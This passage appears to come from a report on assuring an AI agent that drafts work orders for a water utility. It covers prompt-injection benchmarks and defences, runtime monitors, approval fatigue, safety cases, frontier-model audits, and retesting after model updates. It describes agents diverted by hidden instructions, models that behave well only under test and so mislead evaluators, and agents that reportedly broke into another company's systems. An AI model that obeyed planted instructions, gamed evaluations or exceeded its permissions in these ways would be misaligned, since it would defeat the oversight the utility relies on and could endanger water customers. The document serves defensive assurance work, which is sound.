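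They consider that comparison unfair because an agent without the rules would in practice have to ask a person before each risky action. So they counted how often each design needed approval on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and email. These are their results with OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model.

| Agent | Approvals needed over all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
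|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48 | 24% |
| Asks only when the rules don't allow an action | 32 | 36% |
| Also keeps untrusted text hidden from the planning model | 19 | 50% |
| Also knows the rules and plans around them | About 17 | 59% |

On a second benchmark of simulated websites, attackers diverted the unprotected agents in 15% to 61% of cases and the protected ones in none. The protected agents needed no approvals and usually completed more tasks. But the tasks were to comment on a post or upvote it, which the agent could do without reading the post. The guarantee holds only if the labels are right and the user and tools are trustworthy, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes.

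*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests rules of this kind with software that inserts the attacker's command directly, as if the attack had already fooled the model. The result therefore doesn't depend on how easily the model is fooled. In a separate test of usefulness, the rules lowered the score by 8.6 percentage points, even when a simulated person approved the actions they held back. A buyer should ask for both results, because a system that blocks everything would pass the attack test.

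### When there is no simple fallback

Open-ended office work often has no safe action as simple as a pilot leveling the wings or an engineer closing a valve. An agent may not know which steps it needs until it has read a web page or an error message, so a rule strict enough to stop attacks may also keep the agent from doing its work.

Li and colleagues built the AgentDyn benchmark to test this. Its 60 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes and follow some helpful instructions from outside, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. The figures below are for GPT-4o, another older model.

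| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Marking outside text as data | 55% | 28% |
| One of the filters that block suspicious text | 0% | 1% |
| DRIFT, an initial plan that a second model can allow the agent to change | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, which was almost inevitable because every task required the agent to depart from its first plan. AgentDojo has the opposite bias. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require such a departure, so it makes strict designs look more useful than they would be in varied work. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, an option they would have in a real office.

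Vague requests also make attacks easier. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that in two of AgentDyn's three groups of tasks, no attack against any defence succeeded more than about 25% of the time when the user had spelled out the task. When the user did not specify the actions, some attacks succeeded 78% of the time. The third group did not show this pattern.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, accept that fixed plans are too brittle for general work. They would let the agent change its plan if a separate component approves each change. If this component has to be a language model, it should see only a short structured description of the change, never the web page that prompted it, so that an attacker has much less opportunity to influence it. A person would settle ambiguous cases, such as whether to install a software package that a website recommends. The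 agent would be more useful than one with a fixed plan, but it would lose the firm guarantee because the approving model can still be wrong.

The fallback can also be to do nothing. The software can leave an email in the drafts folder or a payment in a queue until someone looks at it. This suits much office work, but not work where delay does harm. If the utility used an agent to warn customers to boil their water, holding back the warning could make people ill. The fallback there would be a prewritten standard notice and a person with the authority to send it.

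The fallback also doesn't always need full verification beforehand. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace it, and applied the method to neural networks that kept groups of F-16s from colliding. The method relies on calculating what will happen next, which engineers can do for an aircraft's path but nobody can do for a customer's reaction to a letter. It is therefore more useful for the pumping station than for the office.

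Grosvenor and colleagues, whose company sells an alternative, take the strictest position, that language models should have no part in automating consequential safety decisions. They would still let language models help people state what they want and review evidence. Narrower learned models could propose actions, but a validated physical model or a fixed algorithm must make the decision. This approach is sound for pumps and valves, because a validated physical model usually exists for them. In office work, the choice is often between requiring a person's approval and giving the system a narrower task.

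### Human approval and manual fallback

Human approval works when decisions are few and the person can enforce a refusal. In the F-16 incident, the instructor had the information and knew what to do, but could not control the student's aircraft. The instructor called on the student to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, and the automatic system acted at about the time of the third call. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants authorities to ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

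Even a person with full control gets tired of constant requests, a problem that Kolluri and colleagues call "confirmation fatigue". If one in 500 of the utility's drafts is dangerous, a planner who reviews 240 drafts a day will see a dangerous one about every two days. A planner who catches 95% of these will let one through about every six weeks, while a tired planner who catches only half will let one through about every four days.

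Attackers can also try to deceive the person who approves the system's actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a harmful command can look innocuous and that hidden characters in an email can carry data that even a careful reader would miss. Checking is harder still when an assistant reads its proposals aloud. The approval screen should therefore show the original records and where each fact came from.

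The best remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email lists ten jobs for an agent. A person can approve each of the ten actions, or read the email once and vouch for it, after which the agent does all ten. Vouching for the email saves nine interruptions, but one careless reading can let through ten bad actions instead of one.

CISA and its partners warned about lost skills, a problem that develops more slowly. A planner who has spent two years only approving drafts may struggle to write 240 orders on the day the agent fails, and a new planner may never have learned how. The utility can't rely on a manual fallback that nobody practises. It can switch the agent off for one shift a month, with extra staff on hand, and count how many orders the planner completes and how many are wrong.

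### Limits for the utility's agent

The summarising version needs little beyond the full alarm list as a fallback. For the drafting version, the utility should start with the contractors' notes. A separate model without tools could read each note and return only an equipment number and one of four answers: repaired, needs repair, inspected, or unclear. Ordinary code would check that the number exists. An instruction hidden in a note would then never reach the model that drafts orders. The planner would lose some detail unless the screen also showed the original note, and contractors could still lie about repairs, as they can without the system.

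The version that issues orders alone needs a monitor that can refuse them. Suppose a district gets its water from a hilltop tank and uses 300 cubic metres an hour. If both pumps stopped, staff would take half an hour to notice and a crew two hours to restart one. The tank would have to hold

300 × 2.5 = 750 cubic metres

for customers to keep their supply. The monitor would therefore pass an order to switch off a pump only if the other pump works and the tank holds more than 750 cubic metres. It would take both facts from live instruments and ignore the agent's explanation. Any other shutdown would go to the control room.

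The monitor also has to account for orders that crews haven't carried out yet. Otherwise, at 11 p.m. it could approve an order to shut off the main pump because the standby is working, then ten minutes later approve an order to shut off the standby because the main pump is still running, and both would be off by morning.

The monitor is simple enough to test in every case, which is impossible for the agent. At a station with six pumps, each running, ready or out of service, the pumps have 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations of states. The tank can be above or below its limit, and the order can be for any one of the six pumps, so there are 8,748 cases in total. An engineer can test them all in minutes. If the monitor passes and its instruments are independent of the agent, the utility can argue for lowering this version from high-grade to medium.

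The monitor checks only the orders the agent issues, so it cannot prevent the harm a failing chlorine pump can do when the agent issues no order. A second fixed rule should send any chlorine or pressure alarm to the planner if the agent has not issued an order within, say, 15 minutes. If the monitor blocks three orders in an hour, the software should hand all the work back to the planner. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that return control as soon as conditions look safe from those that wait for a set release condition. The utility should choose the second kind, with a person's approval as the release condition, because an agent that has just tried to switch off three pumps may be following someone else's instructions.

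## Having the evidence checked independently

By now the utility has test results, lists of permissions and plans for when the agent fails. Most of this evidence comes from staff who want the agent to work or from the company that sells the model. Before anyone relies on the evidence, someone has to turn it into an argument, and someone else has to look for weak points in that argument.

### An assurance case for the drafting agent

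An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers usually call it a safety case if the claim concerns safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent can't approve its own orders". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as test data or a log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, so that a reviewer doesn't have to guess what each document is supposed to prove.

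*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives the top claim a general form, which is that within its defined scope, the system will do its job without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in use. The utility has to replace "unacceptable" with a number. For the version of the agent that drafts orders, the top claim could be that a dangerous order will reach a crew less than once in two years, provided the agent works only on the listed sites and the planner approves every order. Three sub-claims support the top claim.

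| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent drafts a dangerous order less than once in 10,000 | It handled 30,000 live alarms without a dangerous draft while the planner wrote the real orders |
| The planner rejects at least 95% of dangerous drafts | Over three months, an engineer planted 59 dangerous drafts in the queue, and the planner rejected them all |
| No order reaches a crew without the planner's approval, and no contractor's text reaches the model that writes the drafts | The system refused every attempt to approve an order from the agent's account, and hidden instructions in test notes never got through |

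The engineer planted 59 drafts because a planner who catches fewer than 95% would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 59. The argument is then a multiplication. At 240 drafts a day, the agent writes 87,600 a year, so the number of dangerous orders that reach a crew is at most

87,600 × 1/10,000 × 5% ≈ 0.44 a year,

or about one every 27 months. The third sub-claim is needed because the multiplication means nothing if orders can bypass the planner. The first two limits each hold with 95% confidence, so the utility can claim at least 90% confidence in the result.

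A reviewer should doubt the second sub-claim, because the engineer invented the planted mistakes and they may have been easy to spot. The agent's own mistakes come with a fluent explanation, and perhaps with a false entry in the pump's history that seems to confirm it. If the planner rejects only half of those mistakes, about 4.4 dangerous orders a year will reach crews, or one every 12 weeks. The utility could test this by planting dangerous drafts that earlier versions of the agent wrote, with their original explanations. If the planner misses some of them, the top claim fails, and the utility needs another barrier, such as having the control room check every shutdown.

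### Relying on the model or on what surrounds it

The utility can improve the result by using a better model or a better check on the model's drafts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why the utility should put more effort into the check. Conventional assurance requires engineers to understand a critical component almost completely, and nobody understands a large learned model that well. Under their "dependability" perspective, engineers therefore trust the model as little as possible and rely on simple guards around it, as in runtime assurance, whereas under the "trustworthiness" perspective they try to show that the model itself is sound.

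They accept that many systems need some of both, because a guard may itself depend on AI. A self-driving car's emergency brake, for instance, has to recognise another vehicle before it can stop for it. The utility has an easier task because its checks use pump states and tank levels, which ordinary instruments can measure. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that attention has shifted in the wrong direction, from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

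Lee and colleagues identify three ways AI makes a traditional safety case harder to make, all of which affect the utility's first sub-claim. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, so nobody can be sure the list of hazards is complete. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so people argue instead that the AI is no worse than what it replaces. The utility could argue that its agent makes no more dangerous mistakes than the planner did, but it probably never measured the planner's mistakes. The supplier may also change the model without notice, and the 30,000 trials would then apply to a model the utility no longer uses.

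### Cases that argue only one side

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people responsible for it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash as an example of confirmation bias, which is looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. The format of an assurance case encourages this bias because its writers start with the conclusion and collect support for it.

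The usual remedy is to make people argue against the case. A defeater is a recorded doubt about a claim, its evidence or its reasoning, such as the one about the planted drafts. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) also recommends outside reviewers and "countercases", which are arguments that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. This rule would have exposed the gap in the utility's case at once. The conclusion follows only with an extra sub-claim that the planted mistakes were as hard to spot as the agent's own, and the utility had no evidence for that.

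Defeaters can become another formality, because an author can list 40 feeble doubts, answer them all and make the case look well tested. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording why someone raised each doubt, how serious it is, the assumptions behind it and, if the case's authors dismissed it, why. A later reviewer can then check the dismissals. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports disagreement about how much confidence a resolved doubt should add. The number of resolved doubts is a poor measure of a case's quality, since a long list may come from a thorough search or an easy one.

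According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), the developer traditionally prepares the case and reviews it first, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. Manual review is slow and takes a lot of expertise, so researchers are trying to automate part of it with language models. Using a model to suggest doubts could be useful, since a person can discard the bad suggestions. It is riskier to let the model decide whether the doubts have been answered, because it may miss the same problems the agent missed. Bloomfield's warning about reviewers who mistake fluent text for understanding also applies here.

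The utility probably has no certification authority to turn to for a tool that drafts work orders. For this medium-grade use, the reviewer could be an engineer from another department who did not help choose the product and has the authority to delay it. An outside security tester should attempt the break-ins that the third sub-claim relies on as evidence. The version that issues orders on its own is high-grade unless its monitor justifies a lower grade, and an outside reviewer should check the whole case for it.

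### Auditing the model's developer

Even a good reviewer at the utility can't see how the supplier trained the model, whether it left out bad test results, or who can copy the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check such things at the companies that build the most capable models. The auditors would see confidential information, verify the companies' claims about safety and security, and publish conclusions that outsiders could use.

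The proposal has four levels of assurance. Each level includes the access of the levels below it, and the costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Anything the company hides, and differences between its documents and its practice |
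| 2: moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, safety cases, past incidents, staff interviews | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed models, sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years, possibly several million dollars a year | The weights of every model, training data, any process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion, compromised monitoring or hardware |
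| 4: very high | Continuous, possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier model developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. In January they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become practical during 2027 if serious investment began soon. Level 4 borrows from the way arms control treaties are verified and might one day let rival countries check each other's compliance.

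The rest of the scheme draws on more ordinary industries. Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine secret records under professional rules, and auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, look for unexpected weaknesses instead of working through a checklist. Product testing shows that companies will pay for a certificate if customers avoid goods without one. The idea of examining a whole system as well as its parts comes from aviation. The Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns, are also a warning about letting companies certify themselves.

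The auditors would examine the company as a whole because a correct finding about one model can mislead. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal version has wider permissions and fewer filters. An auditor may also test one set of filters and tools while customers get another. The utility has to watch for the second problem because the agent it rents may lack the safeguards the auditor tested.

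Even a favourable audit would answer only some of the utility's questions. A typical level 1 conclusion might be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That would not show whether the model confuses two pumps. The proposal also leaves out gradual effects on society, such as the loss of human skills and greater vulnerability to power cuts, which matter greatly to a waterworks. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain business from it, although the record of other industries also supports outside scrutiny.

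### What governments do with the most capable models

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. The framework gives the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that security agencies build a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that developers may ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to be covered. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

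People disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order explicitly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security adds that the president would have needed a new law or an existing statute to create such a scheme lawfully, and the order doesn't invoke one.

The other side points to what happened ten days after the order, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't verify its users' nationality in that time, so it suspended both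 models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and the company negotiated the terms for its return in private. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after release.

Both sides are partly right. No developer needs a permit, so the system is not legally a licensing system. But a developer that declines to cooperate now has reason to expect an order under a different law, which gives the voluntary review much of the force of a licence. The review also lacks the safeguards that make a licence tolerable, such as published criteria and a known way to appeal.

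The shutdown shows the utility that a model can disappear within hours for reasons unrelated to the customer, and that every organisation that depends on it will lose it at the same time. The planner has to be able to write orders by hand for weeks. The utility also cannot use the government's test as evidence, because the test is classified and measures skill at hacking.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute also tests models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes have sometimes had deeper access than other evaluators, including to internal documents and records of a model's reasoning, though companies took part voluntarily. They doubt that governments could do most of the auditing, because few can hire and retain enough specialists or keep up with new models. They would leave most audits to private organisations and have governments set the rules and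 penalise careless auditors.

The European Commission has legal powers to check AI models without relying on a company's goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. These powers cover the model and its provider, so they don't provide a European water company with an assessment of its own use of the model.

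### Amodei's proposals and their critics

Several proposals in the United States would require independent checks. The Frontier Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

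Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a broader plan on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe five proposed rules:

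- Companies assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test the most advanced models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
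- Companies may advance to more capable models only if their protections improve as well.

Companies that follow the rules would still be liable for harm they cause, and states could set stricter rules. Anthropic already has evaluators inside the company and plans to try a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

Some critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, and safety experts quoted by Common Dreams expect the plan to leave the most dangerous advances untouched. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei asserts without argument that competent operation and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. The disagreement is partly about what evaluators can detect. An evaluator with an employee's access can find a skipped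 test or a hidden incident report, but if a model can recognise tests and behave well in them, it may mislead the evaluator as badly as it misleads the employees.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) objects to who is calling for a slowdown. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection is weaker against the November plan, under which outsiders would do the testing and the government would make the final decision. But it still gives lawmakers a reason to get advice on the details from people who don't work for the companies.

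### Access, people, money and secrecy

All these schemes need evaluators with enough access. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, who can send a model questions and read its answers. Companies have good reasons for caution, since a leaked copy of the weights could be very valuable to a rival or a hostile state. To reduce this risk, auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and the company can show the most sensitive material to only a few of them. The company must not watch the tests, however, because it could then train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried protected hardware that keeps the model secret from the evaluator and the tests secret from the developer, but only on small systems that customers don't use. If a company refuses access without a good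 reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Qualified people are also scarce. In Britain, AI assurance already employs over 12,000 people and contributed more than £1 billion to the economy in 2024, according to techUK's *One year on*. But the field has no agreed list of required skills and no professional body, so buyers can't easily tell whether an assessor is competent. techUK reports that the government plans a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, followed by professional certification that will probably begin with auditors. For frontier models, Brundage and colleagues suggest training university researchers and letting specialists work under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole result. Many of the best-qualified people own shares in the companies that need auditing. Excluding them all would leave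 too few auditors, so the proposal bars lead auditors from owning shares directly in the audited company and requires everyone else to disclose theirs.

Payment creates a similar conflict. Enron and Wirecard collapsed after their auditors had missed or tolerated fraud, and Brundage and colleagues link such failures to auditors' reliance on a few large clients. A fee that doesn't depend on the findings helps, but an auditor may still soften a report to win the next contract. Other professions often say that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income. Even if every client pays the same, an auditor needs at least seven clients to stay within 15% and ten to stay within 10%. Few companies build frontier models, so an auditor that works only for them would struggle to meet either limit. It could take on other kinds of client, or its money could come from somewhere other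 than the companies it audits, as the proposal requires from level 3 upwards. The proposal also calls for a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron.

Secrecy limits what a buyer learns even from a thorough audit. Under the proposal, the company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The utility should check which model and safeguards the summary covers, what level of assurance it gives, what the auditor left out and whether the company refused any request, because a summary without these details is little better than the supplier's own assurances.

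### Evidence that buyers can share

Most operators of essential services buy their AI systems, so hundreds of them may ask the same supplier the same questions. The British technology industry's trade body, techUK, addressed this in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* in December 2026. It names water among the sectors already using AI, treats the decision to buy as a point when an operator can insist on evidence, and argues that reusable evidence would cut costs for buyers and suppliers. Because techUK represents those suppliers, it has an interest in fewer questionnaires, but small utilities would benefit too.

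Suppose 50 water companies each spend 20 working days checking one supplier's security, training data and model tests. Together they spend 1,000 days. If one independent team spends 100 days on a deeper assessment, and each company spends five days checking that it applies to its own system, the total is

100 + (50 × 5) = 350 days.

Each company also gets a better assessment than it could have afforded alone.

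For this to work, the evidence has to fit into each buyer's own case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds on the cases of its suppliers. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* offers a standard template for a supplier's evidence and advises buyers to use contract clauses to obtain it. A supplier's module should state the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version, the filters and the kinds of input tested. The utility can then rely on it for facts that are the same for every customer, including how the supplier protects the weights and where the training data came from.

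Two of the utility's three sub-claims depend heavily on local evidence, because only the utility can test its planner, its queue and its permissions. The first sub-claim depends only partly on local evidence. A shared assessment may show that the model generally reads alarms well, but it can't show that the model correctly interprets this utility's abbreviations.

Sharing also means that if the shared team overlooks a flaw, all 50 companies will overlook it, just as a fault in a shared model would affect them all. Each company could spend one of its five days repeating a few of the shared tests on its own alarms, starting with those for chlorine and pressure, and send any different result to the other 49.

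## Keeping the approval valid after deployment

The utility's case for its drafting agent rests on 30,000 live alarms, which arrived over about four months. They came from particular pumps, and the agent handled them with one version of the model, one prompt and one set of tools. The approval covers that system in those conditions. If either changes much, the evidence no longer describes the agent as the utility now uses it.

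An approval can also lapse when nothing at the utility has changed. If researchers publish a new way of hiding instructions in text, the agent's tests against hidden instructions are out of date that day.

In a change impact analysis, aviation developers can trace the links between requirements and code, but a learned model has no such links. Retraining a model to write better Spanish may also change how it interprets "LP" in an alarm, and nobody can tell without running the new version. Changes to a model therefore call for wider retesting than most changes to ordinary code. Retesting is easier if the assurance case records which versions of the model, prompt and tools produced each piece of evidence.

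### What to retest after a change

The table applies this to the drafting agent. One of the changes, drift, is a loss of accuracy as the world or the inputs come to differ from the model's training data.

| Change | What to retest | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The rate of dangerous drafts, resistance to hidden instructions, and whether the planner catches the new model's mistakes | Tests of permissions, network rules and fixed checks outside the model |
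| Changed prompt | The alarms the change was meant to affect, then a random sample of all the others | The same tests, and the supplier's evidence about the model |
| New tool | The grade, the new permissions, attacks that combine the new tool with the old ones, and a sample of ordinary drafts | Tests of the old tools' own limits, and the supplier's evidence about the model |
| Drift in the inputs | Accuracy on recent alarms of the kinds that have changed | Results for kinds of alarm that have stayed the same, and tests of permissions |
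| Supplier's unannounced update | Everything a new version requires, plus a review of orders since the earliest date the update could have arrived | Only evidence that doesn't depend on the model |

People easily underestimate the effect of changing a prompt, because it looks like editing a document. A manager who adds "keep orders short" to the prompt may find that the agent stops mentioning that the standby pump is out of service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports tests that the company ran after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual prompt and software. A test result for a model in one set-up may therefore be badly wrong for the same model in another.

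A new tool changes the prompt too, since the model needs a description of the tool to use it. It may also allow more people to give the agent text. If the agent gains a tool that looks up pump manuals on the web, anyone who can edit those pages can write text that the agent may read.

When the model changes, it is easy to forget that the evidence about the planner may no longer hold. The planner rejected all 59 dangerous drafts that an engineer planted, but a new model may make different mistakes and justify them more convincingly. If the new model makes fewer mistakes, the planner also gets less practice at spotting them.

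### Changes approved in advance

Retesting everything and reapplying for approval would be slow for a product that improves every few months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. To avoid repeated applications, the maker can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which it includes in its original application and the FDA reviews along with the device.

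The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency issued it in final form on 18 August 2025, as Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, explains. It recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

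Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those modifications without applying again for each one. The guidance covers the three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to one already on sale, De Novo classification for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices.

For example, a hypothetical program flags suspected strokes on brain scans, and its plan allows the maker to retrain it once a year on scans from additional makes of scanner. Before each release, the maker must test it on 2,000 scans not used in training, including at least 300 from each make. The new version must find at least 92% of the strokes on every make of scanner and do no worse overall than the version in use. If it fails, hospitals keep the old version. The plan doesn't cover detecting tumours, so the maker would have to apply again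 to add that.

The maker thus commits to a test and a pass mark before it knows the result, which removes the temptation to choose an easier test afterwards. But the FDA doesn't review each update before release, so the scheme relies on the maker to run the tests properly and hold back a version that fails.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls give some idea of how well the original authorisations have held up. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of them, or about 6%, had 182 recalls between them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delayed or lost function. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled,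 and the lead author, Tinglong Dai, said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials.

A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, looked at 903 devices and also found more recalls where information about clinical studies was missing. It estimated that devices with problems from incorrect use had 3.3 times the recall rate of others, but the plausible range ran from 0.97 to 10.71, which includes no difference. Both samples consist of devices the FDA had authorised, so they probably overlap heavily, and the second study only weakly confirms the first.

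Recalls that come so soon suggest that many of the faults were already there when the FDA authorised the device. Better initial testing would have caught some of them, but a plan for later changes would not. The best support for change control comes from *Regulatory Insights from 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence*, which found that software changes, including design changes, contribute substantially to recalls. Recall counts also depend on how carefully people check for faults. A device can miss tumours for years without being recalled, until somebody compares its results with what happened to the patients.

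According to Optometry Times (2025), Dai proposes to require human studies before authorisation or else "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work". An expiry date would also suit the utility. If the approval lapses after a year unless someone renews it with recent evidence, a series of changes each too small to trigger a retest can't go unexamined for long.

### Models that change every few months

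The FDA's scheme would not work for a general-purpose language model as a whole, because it depends on a device having a fixed purpose and its maker being able to say in advance what will change, and the model's supplier can't meet either condition. A new version may have different training data, new abilities and a different way of answering, and the supplier can't set a pass mark for every job its customers have given the old one.

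Such a plan could work for a single deployment, because the utility knows what the job is. The planned change would be "replace the model with the supplier's next version", and the new version would have to meet the limits already in the assurance case. Adding a tool, or allowing the model to issue orders without the planner, would fall outside the plan and need a new approval.

Time is the main obstacle. A supplier that releases a new model every four months would have replaced this one before the utility had finished 30,000 live trials. The utility can save most of that time by keeping the old alarms and the engineer's verdicts on the drafts. If the new model's draft for an old alarm names the same equipment, action and priority as one the engineer judged safe, that verdict can carry over. If the new model differs on 5% of the alarms, the engineer has 1,500 drafts to judge instead of 30,000,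 which at five minutes each takes 125 hours instead of 2,500.

This shortcut can miss errors, because two orders can agree on all three points and still differ in a sentence that misleads the crew. The engineer should therefore read a sample of the matching drafts too. Stored alarms also become outdated, and people who keep adjusting the prompt until the model passes are fitting it to that test. For both reasons, some of the alarms should be new each time, and the new model should run alongside the old one for a while before it takes over. Four weeks of running both adds 6,720 live alarms. If none of them produces a dangerous draft, that shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 2,200, so most of the evidence for the 1 in 10,000 limit would still come from the replay.

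The utility can also skip versions. If the supplier's contract guarantees that each version stays available for 12 months, and a retest takes two months, the utility gets ten months of use from each retest. If a model suddenly becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 did in June, the utility should go back to manual work until it has tested a replacement.

### What to monitor and when to stop

The utility can often detect an unannounced update by repeating a small test every night. The agent drafts orders for the same 50 stored alarms, and software compares the equipment, action and priority with the recorded answers. Suppose two of the 50 normally differ because the model's output varies. An unchanged system would then produce ten or more differences only about once in 40,000 nights, so a night with that many almost certainly means that the model or something around it has changed. An update that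 affects only rare alarms could still go undetected.

Some drift is visible in the inputs. If the utility replaces 40 pumps with a new make, the share of alarms with codes the agent has never seen may rise from 1% to 6%. But the cause of an alarm can also change while the alarm looks the same. A "low flow" alarm that used to mean a blocked filter may usually mean a half-closed valve once the utility has fitted new valves. The utility will find this out only by comparing the agent's orders with what the crews found on site.

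Staff should agree on the conditions for stopping the system before an incident occurs, because during one there will always be a reason to wait a little longer.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent's account tries to approve an order, delete a log entry or reach a pump controller | Software cancels the account's credential at once, and the planner works by hand until someone has explained the attempt |
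| The logs or the monitoring stop working | The agent pauses until they work again |
| The nightly test shows a sudden change | The utility goes back to the old version if it can, and to manual work if it can't |
| Four dangerous drafts in 30 days | Manual work until the agent passes a retest |
| Unfamiliar alarm codes exceed 3% for a week | Those alarms go straight to the planner, and the agent keeps the rest |

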